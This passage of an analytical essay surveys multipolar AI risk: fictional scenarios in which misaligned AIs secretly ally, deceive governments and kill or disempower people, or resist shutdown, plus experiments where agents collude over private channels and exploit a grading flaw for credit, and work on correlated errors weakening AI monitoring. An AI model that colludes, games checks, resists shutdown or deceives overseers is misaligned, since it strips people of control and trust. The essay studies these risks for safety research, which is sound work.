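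A misaligned system might still prefer to side with people. One commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that if three such systems existed, one could help people defeat the other two in return for 80% of all future resources, instead of settling for a third. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, replied that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they could neither verify nor enforce it. The superintelligence would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, and any tools it gave them for checking its promises would be deliberately faulty. AI systems also have trouble verifying each other's commitments, but two systems of similar ability would have a much better chance than people.

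### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the best-known example of such a bargain. By 2028, a fictional American company runs a superintelligence called Agent-5, which has persuaded almost everyone that it is trustworthy. The leading Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is less capable but realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two systems have somewhat different goals, both misaligned with people, but they secretly agree to support each other's interests.

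Each system then warns its own government that the other country is developing terrifying new weapons. Military leaders overcome their reluctance to take people out of decisions, and both countries build special economic zones where AI directs factory construction. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

In 2029, the two governments reach a peace agreement that the AI systems have proposed. A jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replaces both systems. It is supposed to promote the success of America, China and everyone else, but it serves a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems. This is the value handshake that Clifton described, with people left out. People enjoy a year of luxury and new medicines before Consensus-1 kills them.

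In the story, DeepCent-2 could be the informer that Brin's argument relies on, because it knows that Agent-5 is dangerous, but it gains more from keeping quiet. The rivalry between the two countries also makes the AIs' plot easier, because fear of the other side leads each government to give its own AI more power.

The deal might be harder to make than the scenario suggests. *AI 2027 Response* points out that a model's values are mixed up with the rest of its architecture, so copying them accurately into a successor could take too long even if somebody knew how. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might then prefer to fight. They might instead sign a contract that lets chance decide which of them is eliminated, which the essay compares to Russian roulette, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

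A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two of the original assumptions. Two American companies are only a month behind the leader, and the leader's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. One of the competitors has an AI, Elara-3, that is aligned with people. The American government orders the two AIs to test each other, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months.

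Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, and human experts find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. By then, Agent-4 has allied with the leading Chinese AI, and copies of it later spread to other countries. The two allies think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they get three-quarters of space and people keep the Earth and the rest.

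People survive in this version because one capable system is on their side and has most of the computing power. The AI Futures Project lists two advantages of aligned systems: they are telling the truth, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and people who recognise this will support them. Misaligned systems have the advantage wherever harm is easier to do than to prevent, and they don't need anyone's permission to act.

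Neither scenario is evidence of how likely its outcome is, because the writers chose which systems were aligned. The second scenario's main author also says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Comparing the two still shows how much the outcome depends on having at least one system that is both trustworthy and powerful.

### Paying a system to inform on the others

Davidson asked why misaligned systems would make deals only with each other. People could offer a reward to any system that exposed a plot, and a single informer could expose all the systems involved.

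In the example with two systems, acting together is worth 30 to each. A system that informs on the other keeps its 10, so people would have to offer it over 20 more, or over a fifth of the world's resources. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has proposed making deals with AI systems, doubts that people would credibly offer so much.

The reward can be smaller if extra resources matter less to a system the more it already has. If the value it gets is the square root of its share, the plot is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 18% share, so a reward of just over 8% on top of its 10% is enough. If the value is the fourth root of its share, the plot is worth only about as much as a guaranteed 6.5%, so the system would do better to keep its 10% and leave people alone, even without a reward.

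Larger plots are riskier for the plotters because they have more potential informers. If each member has an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is about 90% with two members and 36% with twenty. But if all twenty are copies of one model, they may well make the same choice, so the chance that nobody informs could be close to 95%.

People can also make more credible promises, because they can use contracts and courts that they want to preserve for other reasons. The plotters have to rely on partners who are already lying to people and breaking the law. Davidson compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have destroyed the old order. Finnveden replied that AI systems could arrange for each to hold some power after a takeover, so none would need to trust the others' promises. He also pointed out that a few individuals can't give an AI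 legal rights that later governments are unlikely to take away.

Ruthenis's objection is weaker against rewards for informing than against an alliance, because an ally has to keep its promises for as long as it is powerful, while an informer may only have to hand over evidence once. People would still have to judge whether the evidence was real. If a system reports that a rival has made an unauthorised copy of itself, investigators can look for the copy. If it reports a subtle flaw in a design that no person understands, they may be unable to tell an honest warning from an attempt to get a competitor shut down. Finnveden expects people to lose the ability to settle such disputes at some level of AI capability. Misaligned systems would also have a reason to choose plans that an informer would find hard to explain.

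Systems with unrelated designs might struggle to trust each other. Identical programs can recognise each other, as in Tennenholtz's game, but an American and a Chinese system with different architectures would have to do much more to predict each other's behaviour. This makes both a conspiracy and a peace treaty between them harder.

### The tension between war and collusion

People who think it is dangerous to have several competing AI systems often warn both that the systems will fight each other and that they will unite against people. However, the better the systems are at making deals with each other, the less likely they are to fight and the more likely they are to cooperate at people's expense.

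Let c be the chance that rival systems can make deals with each other and keep them. Let J be the chance that they act together against people if they can, and W the chance of a catastrophic war if they can't. In the simplest case, where good bargainers never fight and bad ones never conspire, the total risk is

c × J + (1 − c) × W.

If J is 40% and W is 30%, the total is between 30% and 40% for any value of c. Adding the two dangers would wrongly give 70%.

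War between AI systems and joint action against people don't exclude each other completely. AI systems might bargain badly at first and well later. If the first period carried a 30% risk of war, and the second a 40% risk of joint action if no war had occurred, the combined risk would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. Partners can also become enemies. Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. A flash war could happen even between systems that bargain very well, because it begins with a malfunction.

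Some joint action also requires very little trust. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union were still building thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, but both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to keep most other countries from getting any. Rival AI systems could similarly agree to stop people from building new competitors while remaining ready to fight each other. This mix of rivalry and cooperation is probably the worst case for people, because the risk of war would remain serious and the systems would cooperate enough to keep people weak.

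Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a multipolar world becomes safer for people as lasting conflict between AI systems becomes less likely. That is true if the systems keep the peace because they fear losing a war or because many of them are aligned, but it may be false if they do so because they have become very good at making deals that leave people out. Checks between misaligned systems work best if the systems trust each other enough to avoid war but not enough to conspire, and trust people's promises more than each other's.

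### Experiments on collusion and cheating

Cooperation between current AI agents can easily go wrong, although none of the experiments so far involves rivals dividing up the world. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents assign work to software engineers, schedule meetings, or manage hospital patients and supplies. All the agents were supposed to maximise the whole team's result. In some runs, the researchers gave two of them a channel that the others couldn't read, without telling them to misuse it.

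The researchers measured each agent's shortfall, meaning how much better it could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The two agents with the private channel had an advantage if their shortfall was smaller than the others'. The channel increased this advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least 11 models about a third of the time.

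The advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models when the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, a result that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. An AI judge also found clearly more signs of collusion in the messages of 15 models with this instruction, compared with 2 without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can collude when they have a reason to than that they do so spontaneously. The pair's advantage could also come from better coordination, without any intention to exclude the others, because a private channel gives them more opportunity to communicate.

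What agents wrote often didn't match what they did. Some planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit them, while some pairs gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing private messages and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion. Most of their teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about whether systems from competing developers would collude.

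A Google DeepMind experiment produced both cheating and attempts to stop it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes how 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when, after about an hour, one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grading system. Over the next 27 minutes, knowledge of the flaw spread, and the agents used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. Some were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

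About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fake solutions, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter verification. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules. This supports Brin's expectation that some AI systems will expose others, but it also shows that exposing cheating achieves little if nobody acts on the reports. A company relying on such agents would need someone to read their complaints and have the authority to halt the work.

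AI agents don't always report one another's bad behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which bad behaviour spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. The foundation had no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. However, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been the least likely to object.

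In both the DeepMind experiment and the OpenAI incident, agents copied each other without having to negotiate. That makes the results more worrying in one way, because cheating can spread among systems far too weak to make the bargains Yudkowsky describes. But the DeepMind agents were working together on shared problems, and agents working for competing companies might gain more from reporting cheating than from copying it. An experiment that rewarded agents for exposing a rival would be a better test of mutual checks.

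### Failing together without a deal

Checks can also fail because several systems make the same mistake. Suppose three AI systems inspect a piece of software, and each misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one flaw in 1,000. But if half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5% of flaws, or 50 times as many.

AI models often seem to share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models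 had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model judging other models' answers tends to give higher scores to those that make mistakes similar to its own. A company that used an AI to check its competitor's AI might therefore get a more favourable report than the competitor deserved, even if the two AIs did not collude.

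AI systems could also be misaligned in similar ways. One commenter on Buterin's essay argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If those methods produced a dangerous goal in one system, they might produce similar goals in most of the others, and having many companies would then provide less safety than it appeared to. Evidence that models make the same mistakes on tests doesn't establish that they would share dangerous goals, but it is a reason not to assume that each new system has an independent chance of being aligned.

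Correlated failure adds to the danger whether AI systems are good or bad at making deals. Developers could reduce it by using different training data and methods, and by choosing inspectors whose past mistakes differ from those of the system under inspection. Greater variety would also make it harder for misaligned systems to predict and trust each other, but it would make honest agreements between systems harder to reach too.

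## Could law and trade govern many AI systems as they govern people?

People already live among companies, governments and strangers that don't share their goals and could easily overpower them. Law, property and trade still keep most people safe. Some writers think the same arrangements could keep the peace among many AI systems, even if those systems don't care about people.

### Shared law instead of shared values

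In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not be robbed. Few would look for a country whose people are weak and stupid, or choose one by how its people answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots in the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as people, the best ones are skilled and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. If a robot can get what it wants only by buying it, people needn't care much what it wants.

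Hanson compares people living among vastly more capable AI systems to pensioners who retire abroad. People would have few skills to sell, but they could live well on their property if the AI systems respected it. He thinks this could last if AI systems used the same law among themselves as they used with people. An AI system that let others seize human property would then weaken the rules that protected its own. This argument applies only if there are many AI systems, since a single dominant one would have no rivals to settle disputes with.

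One reader objected that if developers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. But Hanson relies mainly on incentives. Fear of prison may stop even a person who would happily steal. The philosopher David Chalmers ideally wanted AI systems that people could prove would always have benign values and pass them on to any systems they built. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considers it easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to remain loyal in specific ways, and to enforce those contracts.

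AI systems that were aligned with humanity and wanted people to flourish would still do far more for them than systems that only obeyed the law and kept their contracts.

### Why the strong obey the law

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace argues that law protects the weak because a much stronger group steps in when a strong party attacks a weak one. A burglar may be stronger than a homeowner, but not stronger than the police and everyone who supports them. This works as long as most of the group, weighted by power, stays committed to enforcing the law.

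If people hold 90% of the power, they can enforce the law even if every AI system opposes them. But if AI systems hold 90%, people's property is safe only if systems with more than 40% of all power side with them. Grace asks why majorities don't rob minorities more often today. Those reasons may also hold for AI systems if they apply to any group of agents, but perhaps not if they depend on human traits such as empathy or conformism.

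Goldstein also thinks peace among people depends on a fragile set of institutions that may not carry over to AI. For example, two countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would make it harder to find a limit that both sides would respect.

Powerful groups have often obeyed the law because they needed weaker groups, or feared what those groups could do together. Neither reason protected the Cherokee. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. But settlers wanted the land much more than they wanted Cherokee labour or trade, and the Cherokee were too few to defend it. In 1838 the federal government forced them out, and thousands died.

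Powerful AI systems might also change the law instead of breaking it. Hanson acknowledges that a large group of immigrants could vote to overturn the laws that made a country prosperous. AI systems with votes could do this far more quickly, because they can be copied in minutes. Even without votes, they could advise legislators and draft bills. Another of Hanson's readers argued that markets have been fair only where something stopped the elite from cheating, so the law must also prevent any one party from gaining too much power.

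### A game between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. They focus mainly on misaligned systems of roughly human ability, which could do great damage but could also lose a fight with humans.

Current law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The old system then has a reason to resist, and the police and the government would take the developer's side. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict in the table below, which lists the AI's payoff first and people's second. Attacks by people include shutting down or retraining the AI. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently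 stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the assumption that attacking gives a better result than defending.

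Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose people make the AI work for them, but this right shifts 1,500 of the gains from them to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting. People get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to act differently.

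This solution is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would be left with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that required them to give up so much, and the AI would know they were tempted.

### What repeated trade changes

People and AI systems couldn't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange of this kind is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking:

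| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer always the better choice, but it is still better if the other side is about to attack. If trade were worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, each would do better to trade only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to trade. If trade were worth 10,000, that threshold would fall to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work for them. Giving up that advantage would be a convincing sign that people intended to trade.

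The model doesn't include discounting, although most agents value a later gain less than an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if agents discount enough, no number of exchanges would suffice. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts. A 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will end for good has the same effect. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it soon might therefore prefer to attack.

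The model also sets the value of a successful attack at 5,000, no matter how rich the two sides have become. In reality, a richer victim would be a more tempting target.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were far more alike than people and AI systems would be.

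Trade can also fail to protect a minority, as one of Salib and Goldstein's own examples shows. The Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated their property and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, but the Inquisition carried on because it kept the confiscated wealth while others bore much of the cost.

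The same thing could happen with many AI systems, but the model can't represent it, because it treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another. One system might gain more from an attack than it would lose in trade, even if the attack ruined trade for the others. The others would then have a reason to stop it, unless it offered them a share of what it took. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI as one player partly by arguing that the first AGI might discourage investment in others, in which case the world might not be multipolar.

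### The danger of giving AI systems rights

An AI system with money could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights also give it something to lose, so courts could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. They suggest making its rights conditional on duties, such as recording how it uses computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much the violation helped the system gain power, even if it had caused no harm yet. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves.

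Salib and Goldstein expect these rights to make little difference for weak systems, which people can control anyway, or for overwhelmingly strong ones, which would not need to bargain. The worst case is a system in between that trades peacefully until it is too strong to defeat. They accept this risk because their model predicts that such a system would attack if it had no rights. Someone who thinks people could control the system without granting it rights has much less reason to take the risk.

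The duties would also be hard to enforce when countries compete, for the same reason that strict rules fail in Critch's story.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

People can gain from trade with AI systems only as long as they have something useful to offer. Salib and Goldstein think that comparative advantage, the principle Cowen appealed to, could keep people in work. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would lose her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system might similarly hire people for simple jobs so that it could do more valuable work.

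The comparison is imperfect because the lawyer is short of time, while an AI system can copy itself and is short of the chips and electricity to run the copies. Suppose an AI system wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it will maintain the servers itself, because keeping people alive takes energy that it could use to search for primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

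### Living on property alone

Hanson's pensioners don't need to sell their labour. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights remain secure, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above what people need to survive. For example, $10,000 invested at 5% a year after inflation grows to about $115,000 in 50 years.

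But like Bostrom's scenario, this leaves out people who own nothing, and the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. Savings may also buy less than their owners expect. Suppose a retired person has an income of $30,000 and spends $10,000 of it on food, housing and electricity. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until the same food, housing and electricity cost six times as much, the person would need $60,000 for them, twice their income. Someone who owned land or shares in the AI companies would do much better than someone with a fixed pension, even if nobody broke the law.

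Property rights also depend on the institutions that protect them. A reader of Hanson's exchange with Chalmers pointed out that ownership is a social convention, so it lasts only while those with power accept it. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments seldom tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even when those taxed can't vote, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. People would lose this protection if governments no longer needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

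Property could therefore support people who no longer work, but it probably wouldn't protect them unless they had the power to defend it or AI systems were motivated to defend it for them.

### Stronger institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more faith in human institutions, which they see as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. They regard alignment as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected.

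Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records may keep operating during a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a misaligned AI system or one that obeys a criminal. Resilience is especially useful in a world with many AI systems, because nobody could make sure all of them were safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it like a separate species. If they are right, the law can continue to govern AI through the people and companies that use it, without anyone having to make peace with the AI systems themselves.

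However, slow institutions protect people only until competition leads companies and governments to bypass them. The delay might still give people several valuable years to strengthen their institutions.

### Rules designed for AI agents

Pierucci and colleagues propose institutions designed for AI agents. Their "governance graph" specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how to record and review evidence. Monitoring continues while the agents work, and a network of people and AI agents enforces the rules with rewards and penalties. They aim to make following the rules each agent's best choice, even if its training gave it goals that nobody intended.

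Suppose two AI agents that set prices can each gain 10 by colluding. If monitors catch one case in five, the fine has to be above 50 to make collusion unprofitable. If the agents learn to hide it and monitors catch only one case in fifty, the fine has to be above 500. An agent without money can't pay either fine, so the rules would have to penalise its owner or let it own property, as Salib and Goldstein suggest.

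Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, describe what such rules might look like in copyright licensing. By April 2026, AI companies and copyright holders had made about 280 licensing deals, but a single writer or artist can't easily negotiate with every AI company. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment on their behalf. They expect these agents to sometimes miscoordinate, clash and collude, so their design combines ordinary law, technical rules for the agents, and oversight of the market as a whole.

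Both designs need an enforcer that the agents can't overpower or deceive. This is realistic for today's licensing agents, because a court can order their owners to pay. Enforcement would be much harder with agents more capable than the people supervising them. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they might share the agents' blind spots or collude with them.

### No court above rival states

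These proposals are least convincing for AI systems that serve rival states. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to companies and people within a country, where police and judges can enforce the law. No court can force a powerful state to obey. If a government ordered an AI system to attack another country, the system's contract with someone in that country would not stop the attack, and the government could refuse to enforce the contract.

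States keep many agreements that no court enforces because they expect to need each other again. A state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage has much less reason to keep them. Rivalry could also weaken the law at home, since a government that fears falling behind may exempt its military AI or its leading AI company from rules that everyone else has to follow.

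## Are several systems more dangerous than one?

War, reckless haste and gradual disempowerment are reasons to fear a world with several powerful AI systems. Whether a single system would be safer depends largely on how many systems would have to be aligned for people to be safe, and on who would control that single system.

### One draw or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems coexist, about 10% of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive with many systems, as long as the aligned ones form a "critical mass".

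The comparison depends on the size of that critical mass, which they don't specify. The table gives the chances for a single system and for ten equally powerful systems whose alignment is independent. The figures are illustrative because nobody knows how likely alignment is.

| | 10% chance each | 50% chance each | 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single system is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
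| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least five of ten are aligned | 0.16% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| All ten are aligned | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 35% |

In every column of the table, ten systems are safer than one if people need only one aligned system as an ally, and more dangerous if all ten must be aligned. For numbers in between, the answer depends on how likely each system is to be aligned. If each has a 10% chance, ten systems are safer than one when people need two allies (a 26% chance of having enough) but not when they need three (7%). If each has a 90% chance, ten are safer when people need eight allies (93%) but not when they need nine (74%).

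Having more independent systems makes the outcome more certain, whether good or bad. If each of 1,000 systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. People would then almost certainly have enough allies to be safe if they needed 50, and too few if they needed 150. A single system would give them a 10% chance of safety in either case.

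If alignment succeeds or fails for all systems together, for example because every developer uses the same method, ten systems are as safe as one. If shared methods only partly link the outcomes, they help people who need every system to be aligned but hurt people who need only one aligned ally. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten systems succeed or fail together and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 38%, compared with 65% if the outcomes were fully independent. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten are aligned is 62%, compared with 35% under full independence.

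The number of developers may also change each one's chance of success. If one unhurried developer would have a 50% chance, but ten racing developers would have only 30% each, the chance that at least five of the ten succeed is 15%, compared with 62% if each had a 50% chance. Ten systems would then be safer than one only if people needed fewer than five of them as allies.

### How many allies people would need

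If a single rogue system can cause a catastrophe, every system has to be aligned to prevent one. A rogue system might be able to do so with an engineered disease, because releasing the disease could be much easier than protecting everyone from it. People are also easy to kill, while an AI system can keep backups of itself. Defenders can fail even when they far outnumber attackers, as they did when assassins killed four American presidents.

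If defence is strong, it may be enough for a majority of AI systems, or even a large minority, to be aligned. The aligned systems could police the others by watching for attacks, repairing software and cutting off a rogue system's access to computers.

People may need more developers to be careful as AI improves. While systems are still too weak to cause a global catastrophe, one careful developer can help everyone by discovering a reliable alignment method or proving that ordinary training produces dangerous goals. At this stage, more developers mean more chances of such a discovery, although a company might not want to share it with competitors. Once AI can design weapons that could kill billions of people, one careless developer could do more harm than a careful one could prevent.

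Strong defences around data centres make it hard for a misaligned system to disable its rivals, but they also make it hard for aligned systems to disable it. People might then be safe from a sudden takeover while dangerous systems stayed in place and waited for a better opportunity.

### Obedient systems with rival owners

The calculations so far are about alignment with humanity as a whole. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what would happen if every AGI instead reliably obeyed its owner. It predicts that developers will build obedient systems first, partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. Obedience also seems easier to achieve than concern for all humanity, and it lets an owner correct mistakes.

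The owner of the first AGI could try to stop anyone else from building one, which some researchers call a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, this would require ordinary methods such as hacking into rival projects and then watching for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

If nobody stops the spread of AGI, more and more people will own systems that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner might order a system to hide, build automated factories underground or far from Earth, and grow stronger until it can win. The essay compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Whoever attacks first probably wins and the losers never get another turn, so even a peaceful owner has a reason to strike first.

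The number of owners matters because it takes only one to attack. If, for example, each owner had an independent 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack order over 50 years would be about 22% with five owners and 99% with a hundred. With five owners over 500 years, it would be about 92%. The essay gives no figures but similarly suggests that a handful of governments might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear-armed states do now, but not indefinitely unless their AI systems find better ways to cooperate.

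After discussing the argument with readers, the essay's author came to expect that the first owners of AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGI spread. The author hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. They could later build a system aligned with humanity, but everyone else would have to trust them to give up their power at that point.

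The argument's weakest step is the claim that the first attacker probably wins. Attacking would be much riskier for an owner if victims could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, or if other owners could find the hidden factories. According to the essay, a coalition of AGIs might be able to watch the whole world for such preparations, but probably not without destroying privacy.

Suppose every system does exactly what its owner wants. A single owner would have no rivals to attack, but could still be a tyrant. If 5% of possible owners would seize the world if they could, the chance of getting such an owner is 5% with one owner and about 40% with ten. Here too, the comparison depends on defence. Ten owners are more dangerous if the first attacker wins, but they may be safer if the other nine can stop the attack.

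### One large risk or a small one every year

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict between systems is likely enough, it might be safer to take a one-time risk on a single system. Suppose a single system carries a one-time 30% risk of catastrophe, and a world with several systems carries a 1% risk every year. The world with several systems is safer for the first 35 years, after which its total risk passes 30%.

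If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, for example because treaties and defences improve, the total risk never reaches 10%. Anyone who prefers a multipolar world for the long term therefore has to explain why it would be fairly safe at first and why it would become safer over time.

The risk from a single system may also recur over time. If people control it, a decent leader could die and leave it to a cruel one. If it acts for itself, its goals could change as it redesigns itself.

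### What a single system would put at risk

If a dominant system is misaligned, it might not let people try again. Developers have improved the behaviour of language models mostly by trial and error, and researchers in 2015 could hardly have devised in advance a method that would work on GPT-4. With several systems, people could learn from the first failure, if they survived it, and build something better.

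A dominant system that works as intended could still allow a small group to rule everyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help such a group seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out.

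One of the report's scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the American government merges AI development into a single project. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside auditors find nothing because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army adopts the compromised systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

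A single project makes this kind of coup easier because nobody else can check its work. Several projects of similar ability could inspect each other's systems, and an army could buy from more than one of them. A single project would also have no competitors pushing it to sell its best models, so fewer outsiders would have AI good enough to help them resist. Forethought still considers coups a serious risk when there are several projects.

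Such a regime might never end. *What is lock-in?* describes the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which uses Bostrom's idea of a singleton and says that an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time. Past dictatorships have ended because dictators died, made mistakes or lost wars. An AI system could preserve a dictator's goals indefinitely, and Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that better prediction would make serious mistakes much rarer. Rulers who settled other star systems might also be able to hold them forever if distance makes them very easy to defend.

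*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds several dangers that don't require a coup. The essay comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI. It argues that competition for control of an all-powerful organisation would favour ruthless people, and that large institutions tend to become rigid and resist new ideas. One organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many independent ones would, so its AI might deceive it more easily. The essay also claims that history links unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide. This historical evidence is weaker, because no government has ever ruled the whole world, and national dictatorships have usually had foreign rivals.

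Rival states might also launch a preventive attack, as Delaney described. Suppose a single system has a 90% chance of being aligned with its owners, the owners have a 70% chance of governing tolerably, and the chance of getting that far without a catastrophic war is 80%. If the three are independent, the chance of a good outcome is only about 50%.

The number of AI systems is also different from the number of people with power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders would be between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. More powerholders bring more moral views and more chances to compromise, but also more conflict. By this estimate, one system that answers to a million people could be better than ten systems that each answer to one person. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power,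 such as its unfairness.

### Merging the leading projects

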